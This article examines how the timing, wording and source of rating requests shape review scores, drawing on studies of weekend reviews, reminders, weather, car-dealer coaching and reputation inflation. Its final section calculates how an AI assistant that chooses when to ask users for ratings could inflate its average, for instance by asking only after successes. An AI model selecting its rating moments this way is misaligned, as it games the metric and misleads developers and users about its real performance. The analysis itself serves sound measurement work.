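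Avoiding weekend reviews would raise most scores very little. If two in seven reviews arrive at the weekend and average 0.04 stars lower, replacing them all with typical weekday reviews would raise the overall average by only about 0.01 stars. Even on kununu the gain would be about 0.03, because few people write there at weekends.

Measures that use cut-offs vary more with timing. Bayerl and colleagues counted five-star reviews as promoters and reviews of one to three stars as detractors. On the 26 platforms, the resulting Net Promoter Score was 3.6 points lower for weekend reviews.

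They also argue that weekends matter for products with few reviews. Up to 6% of products with only three or four reviews would gain at least half a star without the reviews from people who review only at weekends. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing any review from a set of three can change the average a lot, and the calculation counts only products that gain.

The pattern is unlikely to be an accident. It remained on 24 of the 26 platforms when the researchers compared reviews of the same product, business or employer. The lowest ratings came on Fridays on an Iranian shopping site and on Saturdays in Google reviews of Israeli businesses, which are the main days of rest in those countries.

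German public holidays provide an even clearer check. Reformation Day, 31 October, is a holiday only in certain mostly Protestant states, and All Saints' Day, 1 November, only in certain mostly Catholic ones. On 31 October, employer reviews averaged 3.28 in the Protestant states and 3.52 in the Catholic ones. The next day they averaged 3.50 in the Protestant states and 3.26 in the Catholic ones, a reversal that a lasting difference between the regions could not produce.

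Bad weekend service does not generally explain the pattern either. The gap was somewhat larger for businesses that get crowded on Saturdays, such as restaurants, but it also appeared among those that were equally busy all week. On yourXpert, a legal advice site, ratings were lower when clients wrote their reviews at a weekend, but did not depend on the day of the consultation.

### Who reviews at weekends

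Bayerl and colleagues think ratings are lower at weekends mainly because different people write reviews then, which is a selection effect. On average across the platforms where they could follow individual reviewers, 64% of reviewers wrote only on weekdays, 17% only at weekends and 19% on both. The weekend-only reviewers gave ratings 0.053 stars lower than the weekday-only reviewers. People who wrote on both also gave lower ratings at weekends, but only by 0.027 stars and less consistently across platforms.

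This comparison may overstate selection. Anyone who has written only one review counts as a weekday-only or weekend-only reviewer. If a bad Saturday lowered that person's single rating, the comparison would count the effect of the day as a difference between people. On Amazon, the gap between the two groups was 0.03 stars overall and still 0.02 among people with at least two reviews.

There are other signs that weekend-only and weekday-only reviewers differ. The weekend-only reviewers had on average three fewer friends on Yelp and one fewer on Dianping, a Chinese restaurant site. In three Amazon product categories, they used more words about sadness and fewer about social life. Bayerl and colleagues suggest that they are lonelier, but the differences in wording are very small. Social words made up 6.16% of the weekend-only reviewers' text and 6.25% of the weekday-only reviewers' text.

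### Choosing the day of the request

A company can choose when to ask customers for a review, but not when they write it. Among kununu reviews that followed an emailed request, those written at weekends averaged 3.69, compared with 3.86 on weekdays. But the researchers did not know when kununu had sent the emails, and someone may well answer Thursday's email on Sunday.

Bayerl and colleagues ran two randomised experiments to test directly whether the day of the request affects ratings. In one, they recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a service that finds paid participants for research, and invited half on a Wednesday and half on a Saturday to review a restaurant, a hotel and a piece of software. The Wednesday ratings averaged 4.12 and the Saturday ratings 4.07. If the day made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time (p = 0.33).

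There is stronger evidence that the day of the invitation changed who answered. From groups of equal size, the Wednesday invitation brought 380 usable responses and the Saturday one 281. Saturday's respondents had also written fewer reviews, 4.2 on average compared with 5.5 for Wednesday's.

The other experiment took place on OMR Reviews, a site for business software. The site emailed 12,500 users, half on a Wednesday and half on a Saturday, and only 70 wrote a review. On a scale longer than five stars, the Wednesday group averaged 8.03 and the Saturday group 7.61. Again, the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 3,000 respondents.

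Both experiments point toward more negative reviews after weekend requests, as do the much larger sets of reviews that people wrote after requests, but neither experiment can rule out that the day of the request has no effect on ratings. The article's abstract therefore overstates the evidence by presenting the link as demonstrated.

### Reminders after a fixed delay

The best evidence against a large effect of timing comes from two randomised experiments in South Korea, reported in *Wait Just a Minute* (Jung, Ryu and colleagues, 2024). Both experiments varied the delay before customers received a reminder to write a review. The first involved 8,123 customers of a travel marketplace, with delays of one, five, nine and thirteen days. The second involved 291,954 customers of an online fashion company, with delays from 16 hours to 14 days. For each delay, a randomly chosen control group received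 no reminder.

At the fashion company, the earliest reminder slightly reduced the share of customers who posted a review, from 7.78% to 7.31%, while the latest one increased it from 1.32% to 2.16%. Jung and colleagues attribute this difference to two opposing reactions. A reminder can jog people's memory, but it can also annoy them by making the review feel less like their own choice. Soon after the purchase, few people need reminding, so the annoyance has the larger effect. Two weeks later, many people who meant to write a review have forgotten, so the reminder helps more than it annoys.

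A company that waits may still get fewer reviews overall. At the European travel portal in the previous section, sending the first email after nine days instead of one lowered the share of customers who left a review. The two findings are compatible because the portal experiment compared early requests with late ones, while Jung and colleagues compared a reminder with no reminder after the same delay.

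The same researchers report in *When to Ask Customers for Feedback* that the timing of the reminder had a negligible effect on ratings, sentiment and review length. Only the specificity of the reviews changed noticeably. The experiments used random assignment and real customers, and the researchers had expected early reminders to lower the quality of reviews, so they were not looking for a null result. Anyone who claims that timing strongly affects scores has to account for this result.

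This finding does not rule out a weekend effect of 0.04 stars, which would be too small for these experiments to detect. Bayerl and colleagues calculated that detecting it would take at least 30,000 to 40,000 reviews. Even if 7.78% of all the fashion customers had posted a review, they would have produced fewer than 23,000.

Asking after a success differs from asking after a fixed delay, which takes no account of how the customer feels when the request arrives. Suppose a user would give an app five stars after a good session and three after a bad one, and has equal numbers of each. Requests sent after one day and after thirteen days would each follow a good session half the time, so both would average four stars. Requests sent only after good sessions would average five. An experiment comparing the two delays would correctly find no difference, but it would not measure the effect of choosing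 the session.

When to ask also depends on what users are rating. A trip is over by the time a reminder arrives, and a shirt changes little in a week. Users of an app or a support service have something new to judge after each interaction, so there are many more favourable moments to ask for a rating.

Given the null result, a company that wants an accurate score can choose a delay that brings in more reviews with little risk of changing the average, as long as it applies the same delay to everyone.

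### Weather and mood

Whether asking for a rating just after a user succeeds at something has a measurement effect depends partly on whether mood affects ratings. Rain is a useful test because it can worsen a reviewer's mood without changing the hotel they stayed at last month.

Brandes and Dover (2022), in *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, combined 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with weather records for the customer's home and the hotel, so they could distinguish rain at home from rain during the stay. The data covered 3 million bookings and 340,000 reviews, according to British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Online Opinions Clouded by the Day's Weather*. Customers wrote 6.5% more reviews on rainy days, and those reviews had ratings 0.1 points lower.

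The extra reviews are a complication because people who write only when it rains may be harsher reviewers in general. Brandes and Dover used a statistical model that covers both the decision to write and the rating. Augustin, in *Research Design Connections*, quotes their interpretation that bad weather lowers people's mood and leaves them with more free time. Reviews from rainy days were less positive in tone, but longer and more detailed. Hebrew University's *Rainy days make us meaner online reviewers* mentions another possibility, that bad weather brings back more bad memories of the stay.

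*How rainy-day blues affect customers' evaluation behavior* matched reviews on a booking platform with hourly weather data and also found that people gave lower ratings when they wrote while it was raining. The effect was smaller when the customer had had a good experience. But reviews written in the rain showed less engagement, which is hard to reconcile with the longer and more detailed reviews that Brandes and Dover found. Both studies therefore support the effect on ratings, but only Brandes and Dover's findings support the explanation that people use a rainy day to write at length.

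Ratings are lower at weekends, which mood alone doesn't easily explain. Earlier research that Bayerl and colleagues cite mostly finds that people are happier at weekends and post more cheerfully on social media. Review platform staff whom the researchers surveyed also expected weekend ratings to be higher. If good moods do raise ratings at weekends, something else outweighs them, most likely the change in who writes reviews.

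It is unclear how much a good mood raises ratings requested just after a user succeeds at a task. The 0.1-point difference in ratings between wet and dry days suggests a modest effect, but finishing a difficult task may affect people more than the weather does. It is also more relevant to the rating, because someone who has just solved a problem with an app has fresh evidence that it works.

### Which part of an experience gets rated

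Memory may matter as well as mood. According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. If this holds for apps, a request right after a hard-won success would arrive when both the peak and the end were good. The experiments on weekends and reminders cannot test this because they varied the day or the delay, not what the customer had just done.

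Students who rate a course before the final exam cannot judge whether the exam was fair. Students who rate it after seeing their results can, but they may also reward or punish the teacher for their grade. A university that moved its course evaluations from one date to the other could therefore see its scores change even if the teaching stayed the same.

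## Deciding how the request is worded and who makes it

Two customers who have the same experience and are asked to rate it at the same time can still answer differently if a research firm emails one and the salesperson pleads with the other. Coaching means telling or pressing a customer to give a particular score, usually the highest. It mainly changes the score customers report rather than how satisfied they are.

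### Car dealerships

Carmakers survey people who have just bought a new car and use the answers to judge the dealership and the salesperson. As Matt Jones explains in *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores*, many dealerships set a target of 95% or higher. Jones, who worked in dealerships for 12 years, writes that a salesperson who misses the target will probably lose that month's bonus, which can easily exceed a third of their earnings. A salesperson who misses it repeatedly can lose their job. High scores can also bring the dealership more of the most popular cars and, from some carmakers, bonus payments.

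With a target this high, even a good score can make a salesperson miss it. In Jones's example, six surveys at 95% and one at 90% average 94%. A former sales manager told him that making up for one bad survey could take 15 perfect ones, which is correct for a target of 95% if the bad survey scored 20%. In an extreme case of selection, the same manager sometimes turned down a sale because the buyer seemed likely to give a terrible score.

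Salespeople can also lose money over things they don't control. Consumerist's *Car Dealerships Still Don’t Understand How Customer Surveys Should Work* reports that one salesperson lost $100 of a $150 commission whenever a buyer rated the dealership's snacks 8 out of 10.

Many salespeople therefore tell buyers that anything below the top score counts as a failure. Some buyers take advantage of this. *The simple metric that's taking over big business* (Colvin, 2020) describes customers who offer a 10 in return for another $500 off the price.

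Dealers themselves have complained about the surveys. In *Why Satisfaction Isn't Satisfying*, McEwen recounts that Alan Starling called the system "broken" in the early 2000s, when he was chairman of the National Automobile Dealers Association. McEwen adds that the scores may simply reflect the pressure dealers put on customers. He was writing for Gallup, which sells a competing measure.

### How often dealers coached buyers

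Most accounts of coaching are anecdotes, but TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007) has survey data. TrueDelta, a website that surveys car owners about reliability, asked roughly 7,000 of its panel members in the United States and Canada about new cars they had bought, and received 1,728 responses. The table shows what buyers remembered the dealer's staff saying about the carmaker's survey. Buyers could choose more than one answer.

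| What the salesperson or manager did | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned the survey | 25% |
| Mentioned the survey and nothing more | 30% |
| Asked to fix any problems instead of having the buyer report them | 36% |
| Asked for perfect scores without begging | 28% |
| Begged for perfect scores | 8% |
| Said they would get a bonus only for perfect scores | 9% |
| Asked the buyer to fill in the survey while staff watched | 2% |
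| Asked for the blank survey so that staff could fill it in | 2% |
| Offered a gift for one of the above | 2% |

Mild coaching was therefore common and extreme coaching rare. Maurice FitzGerald, who wrote a book on the Net Promoter Score, told Colvin that begging was the rule in American car sales, but TrueDelta's figures do not support this, at least for 2007.

Among buyers who completed the carmaker's survey, 12% said they had raised their scores because of what the dealer said, and about 3% said they had lowered them. TrueDelta thinks the 12% figure is too low because people dislike admitting that someone influenced them.

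The sample was not random, and only 7% of respondents were women. Panel members had signed up to report on their cars' reliability, so they may have been more willing than most buyers to fill in surveys. Some were recalling a purchase from several years earlier.

Car brands whose salespeople asked for perfect scores more often did not reliably receive more of them. Among BMW buyers, 63% said the salesperson had asked or begged for perfect scores, and 67% gave them. The figures were 50% and 23% at Nissan, and 19% and 43% at Chrysler. Each brand had only 42 to 70 respondents. Dealers with low scores may also ask more often to raise them, so the comparison doesn't show that asking is ineffective.

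Coaching may also affect who answers, by driving away customers who are satisfied but not delighted. Some buyers told TrueDelta that they had ignored the carmaker's survey because they felt they would have to give perfect scores and didn't want to. The Los Angeles Times' *Customer surveys have taken over the world* describes a man who had bought at least five vehicles from one Tennessee dealership and liked its service, but had stopped answering its surveys years earlier.

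### Call centres and ride-hailing

Call-centre staff often receive scores for problems that they did not cause and cannot fix. Adriana Bourgeois, who mostly took billing calls for AT&T at Teleperformance in Louisiana, told the Los Angeles Times that callers were angry with the company but could express their anger only by giving the employee a low rating. Misdirected ratings can also be favourable, as when the podcast listeners rated a show on the app's page and gave the app credit for someone else's work.

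According to Bourgeois, employees protected their scores by presenting a rebate that every caller received as a special favour. This is subtler than asking for a 10, because the caller doesn't know the employee is trying to influence the score. Teleperformance did not respond to the newspaper. One former employee's account is not enough to establish how common the practice was.

Ride-hailing companies can remove drivers whose average rating falls too low, so drivers have good reason to tell riders that four stars is a bad score. If a company requires an average of 4.6, a driver who gets four stars from every rider would fall well short, even though many riders would use four stars to mean "good".

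Riders seem to have learned this. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) cites research which found that nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars. The app's design can also discourage lower ratings. According to Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars*, Uber planned to require an explanation for any rating below five stars. Explanations may help the company find out what went wrong, but requiring them also makes five stars the quickest rating to give.

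### Sympathy and fear

A buyer may give a perfect score after a plea because they feel sorry for the salesperson or fear an unpleasant phone call. One buyer told TrueDelta that the good scores were "given out of pity more than anything else". A Toyota buyer told Consumerist that after she gave a low score, the sales representative phoned and told her off.

Such reactions seem to be rare. In TrueDelta's survey, 2% of buyers said the dealership had complained about their answers and 1% said staff had been angry with them. But carmakers' surveys are usually not anonymous, and a buyer who expects to return for repairs may not want to take the risk.

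A study by Filippas and colleagues helps to separate sympathy from fear. It covers a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and design. After each job, employers publicly rate the freelancer from one to five stars. Freelancers rate employers too, but the platform reveals both ratings at the same time, so neither side can retaliate against a bad rating by giving one back.

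In April 2013 the platform also began asking employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the freelancer at least four stars. Almost nobody gave a low public rating and a favorable private answer. Employers were clearly holding back criticism in public, but this alone does not show why, since they might have wanted to spare the freelancer or to avoid complaints and a loss of cooperation.

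A later change gives better evidence. In March 2015 the platform announced that it would show the average of employers' private scores, by then on a scale of 0 to 10, on each freelancer's profile. It updated the average only after five new scores had arrived, so freelancers usually could not tell who had given which score. In a revised version of the paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) explain that if employers had been worried only about retaliation, the change should have made little difference, because they were still anonymous. If they cared about freelancers' prospects, private scores should have risen, because a bad score could now lose a freelancer work.

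The scores did rise. To check whether freelancers had improved, the researchers trained a model to predict the private score from the employer's written comments. After the change, the actual scores rose by about 0.13 points compared with the predicted ones. Part of that rise came gradually over the following months.

This supports sympathy as a cause, though the effect was small, about 8% of a standard deviation. But once the scores were public, freelancers had a reason to ask for high ones, as Filippas and colleagues acknowledge, and those requests could explain some of the rise. Some employers may also not have trusted the anonymity.

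The evidence on fear is more limited. Filippas and colleagues cite research on Airbnb in which hiding each side's review until both had written one reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.5 percentage points. Fear of a bad review in return therefore explains little of Airbnb's high scores, but hosts could still complain in other ways. A carmaker could test the effect of fear directly by telling a random half of its buyers that nobody at the dealership would see their individual answers.

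### Reputation inflation

The average public rating in the labour market also rose, from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years. Filippas and colleagues use the term "reputation inflation" for any part of the rise that came from employers giving higher ratings without being more satisfied.

To separate inflation from real improvement, the researchers compared the stars with the written comments. They trained a model to predict star ratings from comments in the earliest quarter of their data, then applied it to later comments. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars at the beginning of 2006 to 4.86 ten years later, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 from the later comments. They attributed the remaining 0.61 stars, about 68% of the rise, to inflation. A second model, trained on more comments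 from a later period, gave an estimate of about 57%.

They also found that the same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in 2015 than in 2008, about half of the total rise between those years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, according to the 2020 version.

These estimates assume that the words employers used kept their meaning. If employers had also begun to write "great" where they once wrote "good", the model would count the change as better work, and the true share due to inflation would be higher than estimated.

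Filippas and colleagues think that ratings keep rising because the same score does more harm as the average goes up. Four stars made a freelancer look better than most when the average was 3.74, but much worse than most at an average of 4.85. An employer who wants to call the work "good" without hurting the freelancer now has to give five stars, which raises the average further and makes four stars even more harmful.

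Their mathematical model describes part of this process. In the model, a rating is either good or bad, and an employer who received bad work decides whether to report it. The employer gets a benefit b from telling the truth but suffers a fraction c of the freelancer's loss, through guilt or the freelancer's complaints. If a bad rating lowers the freelancer's next wage by Δw, the employer reports the bad work only if b > c × Δw.

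The loss depends on how many other employers are honest. Suppose a fraction θ of freelancers are highly skilled and succeed with probability q_H, while the others succeed with probability q_L. Let k be the overall chance of bad work and p the fraction of disappointed employers who report it. Then:

Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

Suppose half of the freelancers succeed 90% of the time, the other half succeed 50% of the time, and a successful job is worth $100. If every employer is honest, a freelancer's next wage is $19 lower after a bad rating than after a good one. If only half of the disappointed employers are honest, the difference is about $16.

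In the model, a bad rating does less harm as ratings inflate, which seems to contradict the explanation above. This happens because a good rating is worth less when many employers give one for bad work, while the meaning of a bad rating stays the same. As the penalty shrinks, more employers are willing to be honest, so inflation slows and eventually stops. The labour market's scores did rise fastest in the early years and then level off.

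The model has only two ratings, so it doesn't cover four-star ratings. The claim that a given number of stars becomes more harmful is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model.

Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues had data over time, including a home-sharing site and another labour market. In all four, people rated other people. The researchers point out that product ratings are lower and more varied, and in some cases fall over time, which fits their view that raters are trying not to hurt anyone.

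### Gifts and favours

Some dealers offer rewards for good scores. Vivek Astvansh, who teaches at Indiana University, told the Los Angeles Times that a salesperson had offered him free floor mats for a positive rating. Buyers in TrueDelta's survey mentioned offers of free tanks of petrol for bringing the form to the dealership or going through it with the salesperson. Seven percent of buyers received a gift, often an oil change, after answering, but most had not known about it beforehand.

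Offering a reward for a high score is bribery. A gift without conditions may also raise scores, because people tend to return favours. In *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) tested such a gift in an emergency medicine course. They randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 groups and gave ten of the groups 500 grams of chocolate cookies during a session. The same teachers taught both sets of groups, using the same material.

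Afterwards, 112 students filled in a 38-question form. The groups with cookies gave the course a total of 224.5 points on average, compared with 217.2 for the others. They rated the teachers at 113.4 points instead of 109.2, and the course material at 10.1 instead of 8.4.

The students may have been returning a favour, or the cookies may just have put them in a better mood. The higher rating for the course material, which had nothing to do with the cookies, fits a better mood. But a student who wanted to thank the teachers might also have given higher marks for everything. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having someone unconnected with the course provide the cookies, which should improve students' mood without making them feel they owe the teachers anything.

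The result also needs repeating in a larger trial. *Availability of Cookies During an Academic Course Session Affects Evaluation of Teaching*, a post on the economist's blog Supply Side Liberal, notes that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, so they could have tried several analyses and reported the most favourable. Students in the same group shared a session, so their ratings were not fully independent. A lively discussion in two or three of the groups with cookies could have produced part of the difference.

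Rewards for taking part can have a similar effect even when they don't depend on the score. FitzGerald told Colvin that some companies enter everyone who responds into a prize draw, and that customers don't believe they can win if they give a low score.

### When asking for a high score backfires

Psychologists call resistance to pressure "reactance". Jones, Taylor and Reynolds used this idea to study coaching in *The Effect of Requests for Positive Evaluations on Customer Satisfaction Ratings*. Participants imagined dealing with a salesperson, who in some versions asked for a positive evaluation. According to Dawn (2014), those who imagined the request reported an average satisfaction of 6.82 on a 9-point scale, compared with 7.23 for those who did not.

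The request also made participants less willing to buy again or recommend the business, but only if they had a more internal locus of control, meaning they tended to see events in their lives as the result of their own actions.

These results seem to conflict with TrueDelta's survey, in which about four times as many buyers raised their scores as lowered them. But the participants only imagined a salesperson, so they had no real person to feel sorry for and no reason to expect a phone call. They also reported their satisfaction to researchers. A real customer might resent the request and feel less satisfied but still give the salesperson a 10, so coaching could lower satisfaction while raising scores.

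Real customers sometimes punish staff for coaching them on scores. One buyer told TrueDelta that he had marked a salesman down for lying after the salesman claimed his job depended on perfect scores. Another vowed never to return to a dealership because it had pressured him to give a dishonest score. A third gave slightly higher scores because the staff had not pressed for them.

Even a neutral announcement can lower scores if it comes too early. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble* reports that in nearly 90% of about 20 studies, people who knew in advance that they would have to rate a product or service rated it less favourably. They may have taken the announcement as an invitation to look for faults. A hotel that hands guests a feedback form when they arrive may therefore get lower ratings than one that waits until they leave.

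### Opening with what went well

A company can steer answers more gently through the order of its questions. Bone, Lemon and colleagues (2016), in *Mere Measurement "Plus"*, tested surveys that began by asking customers what had gone well. They expected that this question would bring back good memories and that customers who put those memories into words would buy more later. Both experiments measured spending, not satisfaction scores.

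The first experiment took place at an American chain of portrait studios, which invited customers to call a survey line. Of those who called, 7,260 heard the positive question first and 14,468 went straight to the usual questions. Over the next year, customers in the first group spent an average of $143.16, which was 8.25% more than the $132.25 average in the second group. After the researchers allowed for past spending, earlier ratings and local income, the difference was $7.78.

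In the second experiment, customers trying out a business software product received either a standard survey or one that first asked what they particularly liked. Only 90 people completed the standard survey and 96 the positive one. Over the next 30 days, the first group spent an average of $6.66 and the second spent $8.85, or 33% more.

This second result is much weaker than it looks. Only 12.9% of those 186 people bought the software, so the averages depend on about 24 buyers who spent roughly $60 each. With so few buyers, a gap of $2.19 could easily arise by chance. Bone and colleagues report the gap as statistically significant, but they probably estimated the random variation from all four groups in the experiment, including thousands of people who spent almost nothing. Their follow-up tests found no significant difference between the two surveys in the share of customers who bought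 or in the amount buyers spent.

The researchers also found that customers who completed a survey spent more than those who declined, but loyal customers may be more willing to answer. Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2016) show how misleading such comparisons can be. In data from a direct marketing firm, completing a survey appeared to raise purchases by 15%, but appeared to lower them by 17% once they accounted for which customers the firm surveyed and which ones replied.

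The portrait-studio experiment is still good evidence that an opening question can change what customers do a year later. The same question very likely also changed the ratings they gave a minute later, but the spending figures don't show by how much. Colvin lists favourable opening questions among the ways to cheat at the Net Promoter Score, because people like to give consistent answers. According to Research Live (2018), Bone himself recommends that companies keep giving the original survey to a control group so they can still see real changes in service.

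### Who makes the request

A customer may find it harder to criticise a business when the business itself is asking. Fred Reichheld, who created the Net Promoter Score, told Colvin that a company can raise its score by 30 to 40 points by surveying customers under its own name. He cited no study, so the figure is only an experienced consultant's estimate. Some of the increase may also be a selection effect, since people who like a company are more likely to open its emails.

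Asking in person adds pressure. Astvansh, recalling the salesperson with the floor mats, said he found it very hard to say no to someone who had just served him. The customer also has little time to think, and the person asking can see the answer.

Some survey organizers try to keep the rated party out of the process. A dealership chain executive told the Los Angeles Times that the research company J.D. Power sends its car surveys through third parties. Medicare forbids hospitals to influence patients' answers. But an independent sender does not prevent coaching if staff can speak to customers before the survey arrives. Dealers coached the buyers who described their surveys to TrueDelta, even though carmakers ran those surveys.

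### Does coaching only explain the scale?

The best argument for coaching is that customers don't know how a company will read their scores. Matt Jones once worked with a new salesman who sold a car to his mother, a schoolteacher. She gave him 90% because she believed everybody can improve. She presumably wished him well and had no reason to fear him, so she probably didn't know that 90% could cost him his bonus. If he had explained this, her score might have matched her opinion better.

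Suppose that out of ten customers, four would give a 10, five would give an 8 to mean "good, no complaints", and one would give a 5 for bad service. If the carmaker counts only 10s as a success, the salesperson scores 40%, although nine customers are satisfied. Once customers know that only 10s count, the five who meant "no complaints" give a 10 and the score rises to 90%, which is more accurate. But if the salesperson also mentions having a family to feed, the unhappy customer may give a 10 too, which would raise the score to 100% even though one customer was dissatisfied.

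Dealers' explanations are not always true either. Jones writes that an 8 or a 9 is essentially the same as a zero, which is correct if the carmaker counts only top scores. If the carmaker averages all scores and sets a target of 95%, a dealer needs three perfect surveys to offset one of 80%, but 19 to offset a zero.

It is hard to tell how much of coaching's effect comes from explaining the scale. Jones, Taylor and Reynolds tested a request for a positive evaluation, not a neutral explanation of the scale. The rise from 1.4 to 2.4 stars for "terrible" work shows that people came to use the scale differently, but sympathy could also have caused that. A cleaner test would give a random half of customers a survey note listing the scores the company counts as satisfied, without mentioning anyone's pay.

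If the only purpose were to inform customers, the company could put that note in every survey. When salespeople decide whether to explain the scale, their scores can't be compared. In the example above, two salespeople who did equally good work would score 40% and 90% if only the second explained it. The note would also need careful wording. Colvin describes managers whose bonuses depend on the score sending out surveys with 9 and 10 in green, 7 and 8 in yellow and everything else in red. The colours show customers how the company interprets each number, but they also suggest which one to choose.

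Even a fair explanation of the scoring makes the scores less informative. Once every customer knows that only a 10 counts, a competent sale and an outstanding one get the same score, so the carmaker learns about as much as it would from a yes-or-no question about satisfaction.

The request to let the dealer fix problems first, which 36% of TrueDelta's buyers heard, has a better justification because, as TrueDelta points out, the survey may make dealers more willing to fix them. But when a buyer agrees not to report a problem, the carmaker cannot tell whether it affected one customer or every customer that month.

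## Calculating how far control of the request can raise a score

An AI assistant that sends its own rating requests can choose whom to ask, when to ask and what to say. A single formula covers how all three choices affect its average score, and an example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

### The recorded average as a weighted mean

Four quantities describe each interaction:

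- a, the request probability
- p, the response probability, which is the chance that the user answers a request
- q, the neutral score, which is the rating the user would give in reply to a plainly worded request at a moment that nobody had picked for its likely result
- m, the measurement effect, in stars.

With many interactions, the average of the solicited ratings will be close to:

Recorded average = sum of [a × p × (q + m)] / sum of [a × p]

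Both sums run over all interactions, including those that never led to a request. Better work raises q, but a request policy can raise the average without changing q, by changing a, m and sometimes p.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so an assistant that asks a random 2% of its users gets the same average, apart from chance, as one that asks them all. The average is too high when a × p is larger for satisfied users than for dissatisfied ones.

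Survey statisticians have a formula for the same problem. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, attribute it to Bethlehem. The bias is roughly the covariance between people's answers and their probability of responding (how far the two rise and fall together), divided by the average probability of responding. They point out that the covariance is hard to estimate because people who don't respond leave no answers to compare. For an AI assistant, a × p takes the place of the probability of responding. A developer can record a and use it to reweight the ratings later, but has to estimate p.

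### An example with 1,000 conversations

Suppose Assistant A has 1,000 conversations and solves the user's problem in 700 of them. Users whose problem it solved would give 4.6 stars on average, and the other 300 would give 2.4. Everyone who receives a request replies, and there is no measurement effect. These figures are invented. The table shows how A's average score changes if it asks after every success but varies how often it asks after a failure.

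| Requests after the 300 failures | Ratings received | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 1,000 | 3.94 |
| Half | 850 | 4.21 |
| A tenth | 730 | 4.51 |
| None | 700 | 4.60 |

Asking after only a tenth of the failures raises the score by 0.57 stars. To get the same increase while asking everyone, A would have to solve 959 problems instead of 700. Even skipping half of the failures yields about 40% of the largest possible gain.

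Now suppose that Assistant B solves only 600 of its 1,000 problems, with the same ratings for successes and failures. Its true average is 3.72. If B asks only after successes and A asks everyone, B scores 4.60 and outranks A, although A solved 100 more problems. If A also asks only after successes, the two tie at 4.60. An assistant that solved only 100 problems would get the same score under this policy, because the score no longer depends on the number of successes.

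Users' own choices about whether to reply can produce the same scores. If A asks everyone for a rating but its disappointed users are half as likely to reply as its satisfied ones, it scores 4.21, the same as if it had not asked after half of the failures.

A measurement effect can raise the score further. If asking just after a success made users 0.1 stars more generous, about the difference between hotel ratings written on wet and dry days, the 4.60 would become 4.70. Selection has a much larger effect in this example, adding 0.66 stars. With coaching, the measurement effect could be the larger of the two, since a plea can lead a user to give five stars instead of two.

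### Choosing the best moments

Success and failure are rarely so clear-cut. More often an agent has a rough idea of how satisfied the user is, and that idea changes from moment to moment. Suppose satisfaction varies between moments with a standard deviation of s stars, and the agent's guess has a correlation of r with it. The agent asks whenever its guess is above a cutoff, chosen so that it asks at a fraction f of all moments. If satisfaction and the guess jointly follow a normal distribution, then:

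Gain in average score = r × s × h / f

Here h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff. To ask at the best half of moments, the agent puts the cutoff at the middle of the curve, where h is 0.399. For the best tenth, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, where h is 0.175. With s = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the gain is about 0.32 stars for the best half and 0.70 stars for the best tenth.

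A standard deviation of 0.8 is plausible. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) tested ways of predicting how human judges would rate conversations. Predicting the same overall satisfaction score for every conversation gave a typical error of 0.82 points, which is roughly the standard deviation of the scores, although a point on its scale may not equal a star.

The right value for r depends on the work. In *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), which covers 70,000 customer support conversations, a model's predicted satisfaction correlated at 0.47 with the customer's own rating. Conversations with a predicted 5 averaged 4.7, and those with a predicted 1 averaged 2.0. The model still missed most of the unhappy customers, so an agent that skipped the rating request in every conversation the model marked as unfavourable would have avoided 31% of the low ratings.

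Satisfaction with software agents seems harder to predict. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tested several ways of predicting it from records of agents' work, and the predictions' correlations with user satisfaction ranged from 0.14 to 0.29. The table uses r = 0.14, 0.29 and 0.5, with s still at 0.8.

| Moments at which the agent asks | r = 0.14 | r = 0.29 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
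| All but the worst tenth | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Best half | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Best tenth | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Best hundredth | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.07 |

Even the weaker guesses are accurate enough to distort a comparison between products. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* also found a 5.86% difference in user satisfaction between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. If that is a percentage of the average rating, the difference is about 0.23 stars when the average is four. An agent whose guesses have r = 0.29 could gain nearly as much by asking for ratings only at the half of moments it guesses are best, and more by asking only at the best tenth.

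These correlations come from outside predictors, and an agent in the middle of a conversation may do better or worse. *LLM-Rubric* suggests that the prediction method matters a lot. A language model's direct guess at overall satisfaction had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the judges' ratings. Combining its answers to eight narrower questions, with an adjustment for each judge, gave about half the error of guessing the same score every time. An agent can also predict satisfaction without calculating anything. If it habitually asks for a rating when the user says "thanks", it is in effect guessing that the user is satisfied, and that guess has some correlation r with the user's actual satisfaction.

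The formula slightly overstates the gain if an agent may send only one request for every ten sessions. At r = 0.5, an agent that could compare all ten and pick the one with the highest guess would gain 0.62 stars on average, while the formula gives 0.70. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) applies the same mathematics, the order statistics of the normal distribution, to analysts who test a method on many datasets and report only the flattering results. In its experiments, choosing which datasets to report made the weaker of two prediction methods look like the better one.

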